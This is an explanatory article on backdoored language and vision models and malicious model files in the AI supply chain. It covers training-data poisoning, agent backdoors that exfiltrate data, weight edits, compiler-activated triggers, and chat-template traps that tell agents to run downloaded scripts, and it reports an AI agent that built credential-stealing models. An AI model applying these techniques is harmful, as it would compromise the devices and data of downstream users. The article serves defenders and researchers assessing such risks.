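# Backdoored machine-learning models in the software supply chain: how one wrongly approved component reaches millions of devices, and how to check for it

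## Model backdoors, malicious model files and the errors of checkers

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by a computer during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training a good model is expensive, so developers often start from one someone else has trained and published. Hugging Face Hub, one of the most popular places to find such models, hosts over 2.1 million, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

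A model from an unknown source may contain a hidden, unwanted part. This can be a *model backdoor*, or trojan, which is behaviour stored in the model's learned numbers that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. It can also be harmful code or instructions elsewhere in the download, which make the download a *malicious model file*. If a checker approves the model by mistake, every product that includes the model also includes the hidden part.

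Attackers already upload models with harmful code in their files, but backdoors with hidden triggers have so far been reported only in experiments. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that hidden triggers were not turning up in the wild. Researchers had run the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That is reassuring only to the extent that the detectors work, and the same report treats the security of large language models as an unsolved problem.

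### What a model download contains

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, called a repository. A developer can fetch and load the whole repository by name with one line of code. Hugging Face also lets the developer request a fixed version, which excludes any later changes by the publisher.

Most of the download is the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs. A short configuration file, usually `config.json`, describes the model's architecture, including the number of layers and the size of each. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), the loading software has to rebuild the architecture from this file before it can load the weights, and a missing or inconsistent configuration often makes the model unusable, however good its weights are.

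Some models need code that the standard loading software lacks, so their publishers include Python files in the repository. According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for running language models, reads the model's type from the configuration and looks for a match among the types it supports. If there is no match, the configuration can point to a Python module in the model's repository, which vLLM then imports. The user normally has to permit this by switching on an option called `trust_remote_code`. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) notes that loading the model with this option on downloads and executes the publisher's code. The code can be tiny. One Python module in Hugging Face's own test repository *remote_code_model_with_dots_v1.0* takes up 334 bytes out of 25.6 megabytes.

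A language model needs two further parts. The *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The *chat template* is a small script that arranges each conversation into a single string before the model reads it. Chat models need one because they can only continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. A template that doesn't match the format used in training usually makes the answers much worse without producing an error message, according to *Chat Templates*, the Hugging Face post that introduced the feature.

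Publishers can also pack everything into one file, and GGUF is a common format for this. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a GGUF file as a short header, followed by a block of settings that includes the architecture, the tokenizer and the chat template, and then the weights. Software that runs the file loads the template automatically. Anyone with an ordinary file editor can rewrite the template without changing the weights, so a check of the weights alone would miss the change.

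### The two conditions of a model backdoor

A backdoored model performs normally on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen output when the *trigger* is present. The trigger is the pattern, word or condition that activates the backdoor. *Clean accuracy* measures how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. *SoK* (2025) defines *attack success rate* as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs.

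In an invented example, a courier company downloads a model that labels photographs of parcels "intact" or "damaged". The company tests it on 10,000 of its own photographs and finds 9,600 labels correct, a clean accuracy of 96%, as the publisher advertised. Unknown to the company, the publisher has trained the model to answer "intact" whenever a green dot appears on the box. Somebody who knows this sticks dots on 1,000 damaged parcels, and the model labels 980 of them intact, an attack success rate of 98%. Without the dots, it would have mistaken about 40 of them for intact, assuming its error rate is the same for both kinds of parcel.

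The company could hardly have detected the backdoor from its test. Even if five of the 10,000 test photographs had shown a green dot, they would have added at most five errors, raising the error rate by 0.05 percentage points.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, whose experiments with handwritten digits and road signs opened this field, stated the same idea formally. The user measures the accuracy A of a model F on a private set of test data D and accepts the model only if the result reaches some threshold a\*. The attacker therefore wants a model F_adv such that

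A(F_adv, D) ≥ a\*, and F_adv(x) ≠ F_honest(x) for every input x that contains the trigger,

where F_honest is the model that an honest trainer would have delivered. In a targeted attack the attacker also chooses which wrong answer comes out. The attacker never sees D, and does not need to, provided the trigger is rare in ordinary data. Real backdoors fall somewhat short of "every input", hence the success rate.

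Attackers can install such behaviour by *poisoning*, which means planting chosen examples in the training data, during *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of small language models. The models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to the user's suggestion. A working backdoor of this sort has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

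Finding the phrase by trial and error is infeasible because the tokenizer splits it into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences.

### What else can go wrong with a model

A malicious model file does its damage by running code, not through the model's weights. According to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries, an attacker usually adds the code while packaging the model or hides it in an installation script, and the code runs when a user loads the contents. The model's predictions may still be flawless. Malware that an attacker splits into pieces and hides in the weights, for other code to reassemble later, is a borderline case because the weights store the malware but the harm still comes from running it.

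The meaning of these terms varies between documents. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* calls an altered template a "backdoor", although the weights stay clean and "malicious model file" is the more exact term. The US standards institute NIST (2025) includes malicious code in a supplier's model under "supply chain model poisoning", so "poisoning" in an official text does not always mean tampering with training data.

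An ordinary software vulnerability is a mistake in a program, typically made by honest developers, that an attacker can exploit. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used loading library, had a serious one in every version before 5.3.0. According to the entry *CVE-2026-4372* in OSV, a public database of software flaws, an attacker could write the name of their own repository into a field of `config.json`, and the library would download and run the code it found there, even if the user had never switched on `trust_remote_code`. The crafted configuration was a malicious model file, but the vulnerability was in the library. Updating the library therefore fixes the flaw for every model at once, whereas no library update can remove a backdoor from a model's weights. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of such flaws, describes a milder one in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, a range that includes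 the repaired 5.3.0. Those versions copied a Python file from the repository to the user's disk before asking for consent, though running it still required consent.

Attackers can also change the input instead of the model. An *adversarial example* is a picture or text with a small change that causes an honestly trained model to make a mistake. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. NIST calls such attacks evasion and reports real cases, including more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face recognition service ID.me with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Unlike a backdoor, which enters during training or through later tampering with the model, an adversarial example is made after the model is finished. A tester may be unable to tell the two apart. Reese and colleagues note that a small image patch that reliably produces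 the wrong label could be a trigger or an adversarial example, and researchers have even used adversarial patterns as triggers.

Planted backdoors are hardest to distinguish from *natural trojans*, trigger-like behaviour that a model learned by accident from ordinary data. Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 models that nobody had tampered with and found 315 natural trojans, at least one in each model (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). Adding the single word "tomatoes" could flip a review classifier's verdict on 90% of test reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image classifier give about 94% of 50,000 test images the same wrong label. Other researchers' scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

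Tao and colleagues argue that natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. That seems right about the harm once somebody has found the trigger, but an attacker has to search for a natural trigger, whereas someone who plants a backdoor already knows it. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. Intent is not visible in a model's weights, however. NIST cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A checker who finds a working trigger has therefore found a defect, but needs other evidence to show that someone planted it deliberately.

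### One approval, many users

A supply chain is the series of suppliers and steps through which a product reaches its users. In software, it consists mostly of components that one developer takes from another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as parts of an AI system's supply chain. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet all the outside data and models it relies on. Organisations therefore rely on earlier checks made by others.

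Suppose a software vendor, rather than the courier company, had approved the parcel model and built it into an app. If 200 courier firms bought the app and each ran it on 500 handheld scanners, that one approval would put the green-dot backdoor on 100,000 devices. Even if all 200 firms measured the app's accuracy on their own photographs, they would be little more likely to find the backdoor than a single firm would, because it is designed to pass that test.

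Firms further down the chain can check a model better if they have its *provenance*, a verifiable record of who made a component, from what, and what has changed since. A vendor can also limit the reach of a bad approval through *staged release*, sending an update to a small share of devices first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. This works well against faults with visible effects, but a backdoor would go unnoticed on the first devices unless somebody happened to use its trigger.

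### Three wrong verdicts

A checker can be wrong in more ways than letting an attack through.

| Wrong verdict | Who or what causes the problem | What users experience |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful component passes as safe (*false negative*) | An attacker, whose work the check missed | Nothing at first, then harm when the code runs or the trigger appears |
| A safe component gets reported as harmful (*false positive*) | The checker alone | A working program or file is blocked or deleted |
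| A malformed component passes as valid | An honest mistake by the supplier, which the check missed | Software fails or crashes when it reads the component |

Only the false negative involves an attacker. The other two can still do damage on a very large scale. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The distinction also affects which checks are worth having. Loading a file on a test machine is a good way to catch a malformed one, because nobody designed the fault to escape detection, but an attacker can study the same test and build a file that passes it.

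Checkers use two main techniques to find model backdoors. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model on any input. *Trigger inversion* searches backwards from the model's behaviour for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. Both typically produce a score, and someone has to set the limit above which a model is rejected. A stricter limit stops more backdoored models but also more clean ones. To compare detectors without setting a limit, researchers use *ROC-AUC*, which is 1.0 for a detector that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one and 0.5 for random guessing.

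TrojAI's experience suggests that false positives are a significant problem. Reese and colleagues took each research team's best detector in each of twelve test rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged as backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. Some of them may contain natural trojans, which would partly justify the alarms, but the analysis did not establish that. The report notes briefly that false negatives are always possible with detection.

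## How a backdoor gets into a model and survives later changes

The publisher of the invented parcel model controlled its entire training. Attackers can plant a backdoor with much less access, but each method leaves different traces for a checker to find.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Later check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A way to place examples in the data, such as a web page that the developer will collect | Screening the data before training; afterwards, only tests or scans of the model |
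| Fine-tuning by a middleman | A copy of an open model and an account for publishing the altered version | Comparison with the original release, if the copy should be identical; otherwise tests or scans |
| Direct edits to the weights | Permission to overwrite the stored weights, for example through a stolen account | Comparison with the original weights |
| Changes to the architecture | Control over the files that define the model's structure | Review of the configuration and code against the published design |

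### BadNets and the traffic signs

The BadNets experiments of 2017 showed how well a backdoor can work and how much of it can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues used a standard road-sign recognition system and 8,612 images of US signs. They pasted a small picture, the trigger, onto some signs in the training images and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. They made three models this way, each with a different trigger (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) about the size of a Post-it note.

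The three models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor, so a buyer would have had little reason to complain. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

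They then acted as a user who downloads a backdoored American model and adapts it to Swedish signs. As people often do to save work, this user retrained only the last layers and kept the earlier ones, which pick out shapes and patterns. The adapted model labelled 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model adapted from an original without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model.

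The backdoor had therefore survived in a much weaker form. It caused extra mistakes, but most marked signs still got the right label. Gu and colleagues traced the effect to three groups of neurons, the network's computing units, which responded only to the trigger. The user had not retrained the layer containing these neurons, and they still responded to the trigger in the Swedish model. When the researchers amplified those neurons twentyfold before handing the model over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs, but also to 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract, the figure people are likely to quote, comes from this strengthened version.

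### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Gu and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could poison as much of the data as they liked. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the attack still worked when only 10% of the images carried the trigger. Someone who tampers with web pages could never poison that share of a large language model's training text. Even 0.1%, a figure from later research, is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so large models looked safer than small ones.

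Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. The AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, collaborated on the work. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They trained 72 models in all, repeating each configuration three times.

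The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input, which the researchers could measure without any further training. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

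If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 7,000 poisoned documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, based on their average length of 1,680 tokens. With a fixed number, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, and a larger collection of text offers more places to plant the documents.

The defender's work does grow with the amount of training data. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 100,000 of them at random would have roughly an 85% chance of seeing none of the 250 poisoned documents.

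Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. One plausible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned data.

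The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards. The number also depends on what the model has to learn. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools or a web browser) to send private user data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. In customer service tasks, 40 poisoned examples alongside about 4,000 clean ones had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On websites, it took 225 poisoned examples to get any effect. The choice of trigger also mattered. With 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the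 time.

An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often record a strong model carrying out tasks and then train a cheaper one on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the strong model would encounter. It sometimes followed them, and those recordings became training examples. This training raised the success rate of the same hidden instructions against the cheaper model from 17% to 100% in customer service tasks and from 41% to about 92% in web tasks.

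Screening the data did not help much. Boisvert and colleagues tried four general-purpose safety filters on the data they had poisoned directly, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The filter with the highest catch rate also rejected 52% of the clean customer service data. One filter caught 69% of the web recordings with hidden instructions and raised no false alarms. But it missed more than 370 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough for some effect. A filter built to detect this kind of poisoning might do better.

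The filters are also models, and an attacker can poison them too. Anthropic (2026) found that the same small number of examples could install a backdoor in a safety classifier regardless of the size of its training set. With some precautions, an insider could probably do this without testers noticing that the classifier had become less robust.

### Fine-tuning by a middleman

Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the result as an improved version. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested how much effort it takes to poison a model this way. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that she needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and that the model then reliably wrote code with a remote code execution flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on someone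 else's computer. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The article doesn't give the attack's success rate or its trigger, so the test is better evidence about cost than about reliability.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, at AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair faulty code. The computing cost about $30. Whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models were also meant to insert a harmless line that prints "Hacked".

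All five did so in all 613 kernel repairs and in none of the 328 other repairs, and they still fixed the original fault. Most of the kernel tests used files that the models had not seen in training, but there were only four such files. The trigger was the code's origin, which a model can infer from file names and style, so there is no secret word for a checker to search for.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious fine-tuned copy of a model as one way a backdoor could reach users. A reply from flyingpenguin, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, objects that such a copy has a different hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) from the original release, so users who insist on the original hash would never load the copy.

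Tampering with a model changes its hash, which is a good reason to pin the exact version. But checking the hash doesn't help someone who wants a fine-tuned variant, since every honest variant also has a new hash, and it gives no protection if the original developer's training data was poisoned.

### Direct edits to weights and architecture

An attacker with access to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that does this by changing a handful of rarely used neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* recounts a test in which a Microsoft researcher changed ten neurons in an agent with eight billion parameters and asked it to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns. A "connection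 refused" error from the server then triggered the backdoor, and the agent told the computer to download and run an outside script.

The technique also required little specialist work. Anthropic's Claude worked out much of it after the researcher asked whether a model could be backdoored without retraining.

The attacker needs write access, for example through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. This puts a company's own models at risk as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. It recommends comparing each model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of implant tends to make large changes in a few places. The comparison can be useful even when the two models are supposed to differ, but the checker needs a trustworthy copy of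 the base. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) as further routes to remote code execution.

Changing the architecture is conceptually simpler. Gu and colleagues sketched a design in which one network does the advertised job, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer replaces the answer when the trigger is present. They did not build it, because in their scenario the user specified the architecture and would have noticed the addition. Someone who downloads a complete model usually accepts the publisher's architecture along with the weights. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists malicious architectures among the known ways to plant a backdoor.

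A reviewer is more likely to notice the extra part than altered weights, because it has to appear in the model's code or in a file that describes its computation. If no one notices it, further training may well leave it in place, because training normally adjusts the weights and not the structure.

### What further training leaves behind

Developers usually fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, but a backdoor can survive this even when they use plenty of clean data. Fine-tuning corrects the errors a model makes on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so the training does not directly correct it.

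Boisvert and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning backdoored agents on clean data. For customer service, they used up to 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks used in the test and the rest showed general tool use. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For web tasks, they used a clean version of the data they had originally poisoned, which should have been a stronger remedy, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer watching only performance would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

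These agents had started out heavily poisoned, with the trigger in 50% of the customer service examples and 25% of the web examples. A malicious publisher can poison that large a share of the examples, but someone who plants a few hundred documents on the web cannot. The experiment is therefore good evidence about models backdoored by their publisher and weaker evidence about poisoned web data.

Another test used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, on a less heavily poisoned agent (5%). After three passes through 200 clean tasks, the agent's completion rate on test tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. As Boisvert and colleagues point out, the reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent that also leaked data would have received the same reward.

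Other results vary more. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier tried several kinds of safety training on backdoored models and failed to remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues say that larger models in that work were more likely to keep their backdoors, but that the researchers had not planted them during the initial training. In their own experiments, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they call previous findings on that question inconclusive.

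Developers should therefore not rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor, but developers do not have the trigger and so cannot measure by how much.

### Changes introduced by compilation

Before a model reaches a phone or a server, developers often run it through a compiler, a program that translates it into faster code for a particular processor. The compiler may merge or reorder calculations in ways that are mathematically equivalent but give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order affects the rounding. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

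Chen and colleagues compared three models before and after compilation with three widely used compilers. Compilation always changed the outputs slightly, by about a millionth or less, but didn't change the label for any of the 100 sampled inputs. They then designed models that amplify these differences enough to activate a backdoor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the trigger worked every time, and the labels for clean inputs stayed the same. The attack worked on six models and two kinds of hardware.

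They also looked for accidental versions of the problem in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including one with more than 220 million downloads. In 31 of them, they found natural triggers, which are small sets of input features that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. They found these by searching for inputs on which the model was almost undecided between two answers, so that a minute change could switch the answer. This is much less alarming than finding 31 backdoors, because nobody had planted the triggers, and switching between two nearly tied answers gives an attacker far less control than a backdoor that produces a chosen answer on almost any input.

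The designed attack is more worrying for someone who approves models, because a vendor may scan the download and then ship a compiled version that behaves differently. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, creates the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier attacks in which the backdoor appears only after quantization. Tests and scans should therefore cover the version that users will run. A compiled model can be harder to scan than the original, because compilation often discards high-level information about the model.

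## What has been found in public model repositories

The backdoors described so far all came from researchers' experiments. The attacks that security companies have found in public repositories are simpler. In each of the main cases below, the harmful part was code or an instruction that came with the model, and several of the "models" had no weights.

| Case | Where the harmful part was | What the user had to do | Downloads | Known victims |
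|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 suspect models, early 2024 | Code in the model file | Load the model | No figure | Perhaps some users of one model |
| Two broken model files, January 2025 | Code in the model file | Unpack and load the file | No figure | None |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A separate script | Run the script on Windows | About 244,000, probably inflated | None identified |
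| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October 2026 | Python files in the repository | Load the model with `trust_remote_code` on | More than 32,000 | Nine machines seen mining cryptocurrency |
| Models made by an AI agent, November 2026 | Python files, model files and a chat template | Load the model with `trust_remote_code` on, or with unsafe software | No figure | None besides the agent itself |
| Five "uncensored" chat models, November 2026 | Chat templates, plus a program at the end of two of the files | Run a command that the model printed, or let an agent run commands | 2,807 | None confirmed |

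### Early finds in model files

Most of the early finds involved pickle, a format for saving Python objects that many publishers use for models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add instructions that run their own code, and loading the file is enough to run it.

The software security company JFrog scanned newly uploaded models on Hugging Face and found about 100 that contained harmful code, according to its report *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog looked most closely at one uploaded by a new user. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the computer that loads the model. The "backdoor" in the report's title is this connection, not a hidden behaviour in the model's weights.

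The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, and the page of a near-identical model carried a warning not to download it. Both details suggest that researchers made these models. But as JFrog points out, researchers' demonstrations usually do something harmless, such as opening the calculator, whereas this code could give a real outside server control of the computer.

It is unclear whether anyone was harmed. Users reported that a related model contained a dangerous payload, and JFrog took this to mean that they were victims, though they may only have noticed the code. JFrog also ran the code on a decoy computer containing fake passwords. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived before the connection ended a day later.

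The figure of 100 is also less strict than it seems. JFrog says it counted only models with real, harmful payloads, but later in the same report it says most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. A news report, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), puts the number of truly malicious models at ten. Ten is the better figure for judging risk, but it may still be too high because it includes the model that connected to the Korean research network. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many of the other flagged models appeared to come from the same network.

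In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two more models that opened reverse shells. Each pickle file began with the attacker's code, followed soon after by an error. Loading software follows the instructions in order, so it would run the code before reaching the error. Hugging Face's scanner failed on the broken files and did not flag them as unsafe. The publisher had also compressed the files in an unusual format that the standard loading function in PyTorch, the software they were made for, could not open. A victim would have had to unpack them first, which makes an effective attack on ordinary users less likely.

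ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method, since they did not imitate any popular model. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the company's report. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), they had been online for more than eight months by then, judging by screenshots of their pages. The article also notes that one had a name similar to those in the 2024 cases. Neither account mentions a victim.

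Other pickle files were more clearly malicious. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider lasting control of a computer. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* described a repository that claimed to hold a version of Qwen2, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The repository held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

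### Attacks for money in 2026

In May 2026, somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository with a similar name and added an instruction to run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script pretended to load and train a model while it fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The theft worked only on Windows, and only if the user ran the script.

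The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. This is direct evidence only about the likes, but someone who faked them would also have had reason to fake the downloads.

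HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people ran the script, and it identified no victims. It found nearly the same script in six more repositories, which another account had uploaded two weeks earlier. Several of these repositories had the names of well-known models.

The clearest evidence of real damage comes from a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in the autumn. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the research, describes 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, starting in September. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, the attacker's program ran before any weights loaded.

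The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system, restarted it whenever it stopped, and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so removing the miner would not necessarily have made the server safe.

This repository accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security warned that downloads do not equal infected servers, but it had other evidence that the program ran. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, though that does not show how many servers the attacker infected or whether all of them got the miner from Hugging Face. It also watched nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. They stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

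After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese platform, deleted the campaign's first accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote at the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy was still available from another account.

In November an AI agent published malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's investigation of a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys from any server that loaded it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an agent built for offensive hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had made, uploaded and tested the model. The person directing the agent remains unidentified.

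The first model was built to run its code in three ways: through Python files that needed `trust_remote_code`, through pickle files, and through a chat template designed to break out of the software that processes it. With default settings, PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files, and the Transformers library blocks the template's escape. Neither default protects a user who has agreed to run the publisher's Python code.

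Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test triggered the theft and posted the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, this time without weights, and the platform gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else.

### Traps in chat templates

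Two days after the agent's upload, a researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts. All five were in GGUF, a file format that packs weights, settings and chat template together.

Two of the five had a remote access trojan attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files ignores data there, so the model worked normally and the trojan did nothing by itself. The attacker uploaded the files with clean templates, then on 26 November added a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan. The user still had to copy and run the command.

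The other three models targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, which the agent could do without the user copying anything.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads of the two models with the trojan and 482 of the other three, 2,428 in total. By 29 November, the total had reached 2,807 and Hugging Face had removed all five models, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong news site HK01.

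The title of Düzgün's report refers to "2400+ Victims", but the evidence doesn't support that description. Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded either of the first two models before 26 November got the trojan but not the template that asks the user to start it. Some people may well have run the command, but none of these accounts confirms a victim.

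Because the change was delayed, a careful reviewer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. That approval would not have protected a product that fetched the latest version the next day. Pinning the product to the reviewed version would have kept the clean template, but the reviewer would still have needed to notice the extra data at the end of the file.

### Why the counts differ so much

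Published totals for malicious models range from five to several hundred, mostly because the studies count different things. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. That figure can't be compared directly with the five in Düzgün's scan, which looked for harmful chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The scan would not have counted a fake Qwen2 model with a miner in its Python files, even if the model was online that day.

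Some totals include files only because they are in an unsafe format. A pickle file can run code, but its author may have included the code for a legitimate reason, such as preparing the model for use. ReversingLabs acknowledges that such code is not always malicious, and recommends that publishers document it and keep it separate from the model. A scanner that flags every pickle file containing code therefore measures how common a risky practice is. Including researchers' demonstrations, as JFrog's 2024 report does, raises the total further.

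Counting repositories can also overstate the number of malicious models. The AI agent's account had 13 repositories, but only two held malicious models that the agent meant others to load. Nine were malformed tests of loading software, and two were apparently for storing stolen data. The attacker behind the two trojan-carrying GGUF models had created 14 repositories, but 12 were empty placeholders named after models expected soon.

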